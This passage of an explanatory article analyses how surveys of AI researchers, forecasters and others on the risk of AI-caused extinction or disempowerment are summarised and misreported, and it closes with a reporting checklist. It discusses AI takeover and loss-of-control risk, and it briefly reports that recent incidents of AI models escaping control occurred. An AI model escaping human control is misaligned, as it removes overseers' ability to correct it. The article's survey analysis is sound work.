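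Forecasts of dates need more processing than answers to the extinction question. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then took the mean of the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. Each person answers the extinction question with one number, so it needs no curve and readers can check its summary figures much more easily.

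### Precision and agreement

A large survey can measure a group's average precisely even if its members disagree widely. The 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 16.2 ± 1.96 × 23/√1,321, or 15% to 17.4%. This interval shows how much the mean might vary by chance if AI Impacts drew another sample of the same size from the same kind of respondents. It doesn't mean that most researchers would answer within that range, and it doesn't allow for non-response bias or misread questions.

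Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the confidence interval for their forecasts of human-level AI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

When a survey combines the answers of different groups, the result depends on how many people the organizers recruited from each. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts among those who gave the XPT's estimates of AI extinction. A median of all 117 answers would mostly reflect the superforecasters' views. If the organizers had recruited three times as many AI experts, the combined median would probably have been higher, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

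### The main surveys side by side

In the table below, rows that share a letter come from the same survey and differ in only one respect.

| Pair | Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Condition | Time limit | Format | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | ESPAI, 2016 | AI researchers (352 in the whole survey) | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Machines can do every task | None | 100% divided among five categories | 5% |
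| | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI researchers (524 in the whole survey) | Same | Machines can do all or almost all tasks | None | Same | 2% |
| | ESPAI, 2022 | 559 AI researchers | Same | Machines can do every task | None | Same | 5% |
| | ESPAI, 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | Same | Machines can do every task | None | Same | 5% |
| | ESPAI, 2022 | 149 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Typed percentage | 5% |
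| A, B | ESPAI, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Same | None | None | Typed percentage | 5% |
| A | ESPAI, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Same, but through loss of control | None | None | Typed percentage | 10% |
| B | ESPAI, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 100 years | Typed percentage | 5% |
| C | XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | None | By 2100 | Percentage | 0.38% |
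| C | XPT, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Same | None | By 2100 | Percentage | 3% |
| | Existential risk summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | None | Before 2100 | Percentage | 25% |
| | Harvard event, March 2026 | 89 audience members, before the talk | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | AI companies largely unimpeded | None | Seven ranges | 40% to 60% |

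Only three pairs qualify. Two compare random groups within the 2023 ESPAI, and the third compares superforecasters with AI experts in the XPT. The third pair doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups also differed in their social circles and in how many people dropped out.

No two surveys differ only in when they were run. The 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys come close, but in 2023 AI Impacts also recruited from four more publication venues and changed the order of the questions.

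The 2019 median of 2% was lower than the medians from 2016 and 2022. This could reflect a real change in how worried researchers were, the different wording, the different mix of people, chance, or some combination of these. Grace noted that the 2019 question was similar to hers but not identical, and that the sample included some people from the 2016 survey.

The fivefold gap between the 2023 ESPAI's median of 5% and the summit's 25% is just as hard to explain. It combines three effects:

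ratio of medians = effect of date × effect of wording × effect of who answered

The two medians fit at least two explanations equally well. The choice of people could account for the whole fivefold difference, with rising concern and the summit's wording having no effect. Alternatively, rising concern could have multiplied the answers by 2.5, the summit's wording (including its deadline) could have lowered them by a fifth, and the choice of people could have multiplied them by 2.5 again, since 2.5 × 0.8 × 2.5 also equals 5.

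One additional survey, held at about the same time as the summit, could have separated the effects. Suppose AI Impacts had given a random half of its usual population the old ESPAI question and the other half the summit question, and the medians had been 8% and 7%. The path from 5% to 25% would then have three steps:

| Step | Medians | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same population and wording, later date | 5% to 8% | × 1.6 |
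| Same population and date, summit wording | 8% to 7% | × 0.88 |
| Same date and wording, summit attendees | 7% to 25% | × 3.6 |

The order of the steps could affect the results, because safety researchers may react to a change in wording differently from other AI researchers. Averaging the medians in the main table wouldn't give the probability of any particular outcome.

Comparisons within one survey are easier to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP experts' forecasts imply that a deadly AI-related global catastrophe is five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Forecasters on both sides explained that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill the required 10% of humanity, because some expected earlier disasters to prompt protective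 rules. That disagreement affects the level of risk they report but may affect the ratio much less. If everyone's estimates were ten times too high in both scenarios, the ratio would still be five.

Some surveys don't belong in the main table because they have no comparable median. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports results for 24 risks. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could this century cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The 36% is a share of respondents, and one respondent could take "plausible" to mean a 1% chance and another a 30% chance.

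### Newer surveys

Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 ESPAI were "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them, but its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no probability of catastrophe. It also calls the 2024 survey "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", although it lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. This looks like a large shift toward caution, and it may well be one after three years of rapid progress.

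However, the two figures measure different things, and neither is a probability of catastrophe. Respondents to the ESPAI question were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and they could choose "much slower" progress but not a complete stop. Someone could favor a slowdown as a precaution and still feel most optimistic about a future where progress continues at its current speed.

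### How readers and reporters misread the numbers

The median is the middle answer, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. If 100 researchers all answer 5%, the median is 5% even though none of them expects extinction. If five answer 100% and the other 95 answer 0%, then 5% of them expect extinction but the median is 0%. The mean is 5% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

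In the 2023 ESPAI, about 5% of respondents to the main question answered 70% or more, so at least that share probably expected extinction or disempowerment. This share is similar to the median answer only by coincidence.

Presenting the mean as the typical answer is also misleading. "The average AI researcher sees a 16% chance of catastrophe" suggests that a researcher in the middle of the group would answer about 16%, but 53% of respondents answered less than 10%. "Researchers' answers averaged 16%" is accurate, and adding the median makes it much harder to misunderstand.

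The most common shortcut may be to drop "disempowerment" and report only "extinction", which is shorter and more dramatic. This is misleading, and avoiding it takes only a few more words. TIME (2024) reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or similarly severe outcomes. AI Impacts' own summary also says "human extinction or similar", and adds that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more.

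Lists of famous people's estimates have the same problem as a table of surveys, and they give less information about each number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) prints the estimates by Hubinger, Hinton and Musk near one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction. Axios explains that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. But a reader who compares the 25% with Hinton's 10% to 20% could easily conclude that Amodei thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does, which the quotations don't establish. The four men also weren't sampled from any defined group, because journalists quote people who are famous and willing to give a number.

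Readers can also mistake a percentage of respondents for a probability when the question involves both. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security leaders, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This result indicates whether respondents find the risk acceptable, but not how large they think it is. A leader who estimates the risk at 2% and would tolerate only 1% counts the same as one who estimates it at 60% and would tolerate 50%. The 61% is therefore neither an estimate of the chance of catastrophe nor the share of respondents who expect one.

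Headlines can also be too reassuring. The title of Karanam's article is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, followed by "Our survey suggests not", although the UCL survey recorded only each respondent's top worry. A headline such as "Few AI researchers name extinction as their top worry" would have been accurate.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes or quotes a survey on AI catastrophe should give readers five pieces of information:

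1. **The exact wording.** This includes the outcome, any conditions and the time limit. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, shows how to do this for several surveys at once. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77% in five polls, and the article prints the different questions.
2. **The full distribution.** A chart of all the answers is best. In one sentence, a writer can give the median, the range of the middle 90% and the share who answered 10% or more. Researchers should also publish the anonymized answers, as AI Impacts does, so that others can calculate figures the original paper left out.
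3. **Every variant.** If different wordings produced medians of 5% and 10%, readers should see both, along with how many people answered each version.
4. **Who answered, when, and the response rate.** The date matters more when events move quickly. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of the IST survey, said that recent incidents involving loss of control of AI models happened after it closed, and was sure they would have influenced the results.
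5. **What nobody asked.** If the survey combined extinction with disempowerment, the report should say that it has no separate estimate for extinction. If respondents couldn't give a range, the report should say that it doesn't know how sure they were.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* shows how much a short news story can leave out. Its full headline says the survey "Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction", and its opening sentence attributes an estimate of a 5% chance of extinction to "over 1,500" researchers.

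The 1,500 figure probably comes from the five-category question, where about 58% of 2,704 respondents, or roughly 1,560 people, gave "extremely bad" outcomes *at least* a 5% chance. If so, BroBible reported a minimum as an exact estimate, so that even someone who answered 50% was counted as saying 5%. It also left out the more than 1,100 people who answered less than 5%.

| Checklist item | BroBible's opening sentence | What the 2023 ESPAI supports |
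|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Human extinction" | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in one question, and extinction or similar disempowerment in three others |
| Full distribution | A 5% chance | For the main question, a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% and 47% of respondents at 10% or more |
| Every variant | One figure | Medians of 5% for three questions and 10% for the one about loss of control |
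| Who answered, when, and the response rate | "Over 1,500" AI researchers | 2,778 researchers in October 2023, or 15% of those AI Impacts reached, with 1,321 answering the main question |
| What nobody asked | Not mentioned | No question asked for the probability of extinction alone |

A better opening would be "In an October 2023 survey, at least half of AI researchers gave a chance of 5% or more that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and nearly half gave 10% or more. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part." A headline limited to a dozen or so words could be "Half of AI researchers in survey see at least 5% risk of extinction or disempowerment".
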